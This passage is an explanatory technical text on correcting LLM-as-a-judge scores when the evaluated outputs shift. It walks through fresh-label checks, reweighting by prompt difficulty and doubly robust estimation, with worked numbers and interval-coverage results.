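Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 fresh labels for each system or time period, and reusing the old calibration if the average error on them is not significantly different from zero. This check works well for catching large failures. With pass/fail verdicts like those in the running example, however, it would reliably detect only shifts of at least about 19 points with 50 fresh labels, or about 12 points with 200.

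New labels are often more useful for estimating the score than for testing the old sample. With the tuned correction, 100 new labels give the current true rate to ±7.7 points without relying on the old sample. Pooling them with the 200 old labels would narrow this to about ±4.5 points, but only if nothing has changed, and a test using the 100 new labels would probably miss a ten-point shift.

### Reweighting by known features

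Sometimes the team knows what has changed. Suppose that 75% of the old labelled outputs answered easy prompts and 25% hard ones, while the new batch is split evenly:

| | People pass | Judge passes | Share of old sample | Share of new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 70% | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| Hard prompts | 30% | 54% | 25% | 50% |

In the old sample, humans passed 60% of the answers and the judge passed 66%. In the new batch, the judge passes 62% and the true rate is 50%. Subtracting the old 6-point difference from the judge's new rate gives an estimate of 56%, and correcting that rate with the old error rates gives 53%.

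Reweighting gives each old label a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, here 0.67 for easy prompts and 2 for hard ones. The weighted average difference is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−24) = −12 points, and the corrected score is 50%. Unequal weights reduce precision somewhat. The 200 labels have an effective sample size of 150, using the usual formula of the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

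This requires a record of the relevant feature for every output and some old labels in every group. People's standards and the judge's errors must also have stayed the same within each group. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar fix for the error-rate correction, using separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses. That allows the pass rate within a group to change, but each group needs enough good and bad outputs.

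### Doubly robust estimation

With many features, a team has to estimate the weights with a statistical model, which may be wrong. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* combines the weights with a second model that predicts human labels from the judge's ratings and the features:

estimate = average predicted label in the new batch + average of weight × (human label − predicted label) in the old batch

The weight is larger for outputs that are more common in the new batch than in the old one, and for kinds of output that annotators were less likely to label, for example because the content was upsetting. Outputs without a label count as zero in the second average.

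In the example with easy and hard prompts, predicting each group's old human pass rate gives an estimate of 50% before any correction. The prediction errors average zero within each group, so even wrong group weights leave the estimate unchanged. If the team uses the judge's verdict as the prediction instead, the first average is 62%, and a correction with the right weights brings it down to 50%. The method therefore works if either the prediction model or the weighting model is wrong, but not if both are. More exactly, its intervals are valid in large samples if the product of the two models' errors shrinks fast enough.

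The researchers tested this with raters and conversations that differed between the two batches, and with some ratings missing. The table shows the average coverage of 95% intervals on simulated data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES:

| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned difference correction | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Flexible correction by Ji and colleagues | 56% | 66% | 40% |
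| Doubly robust, weights built from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Estimating the weights directly helps because it avoids dividing one uncertain estimate by another, which can produce extreme values. DICES was the only one of the three datasets with real human ratings (GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM). The best version still fell short on it, and its intervals there were about three times as wide as the tuned correction's.

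Double robustness doesn't correct for a revised rubric, because the method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content the same way as before. Both batches also need verdicts from the same version of the judge, or the relationship that the prediction model learned no longer holds.

Reweighting also can't make old outputs stand in for those of a very different system. Landesberg and Narayan evaluated new configurations by reweighting the old one's responses according to how likely each new configuration was to produce them. Even with stabilised weights, this ranked only 47% of pairs of configurations correctly, slightly worse than guessing, because the old system rarely wrote responses like the new ones'. Judging fresh responses and converting the scores ranked 94.4% correctly, and a doubly robust combination with the old responses reached 94.1%.
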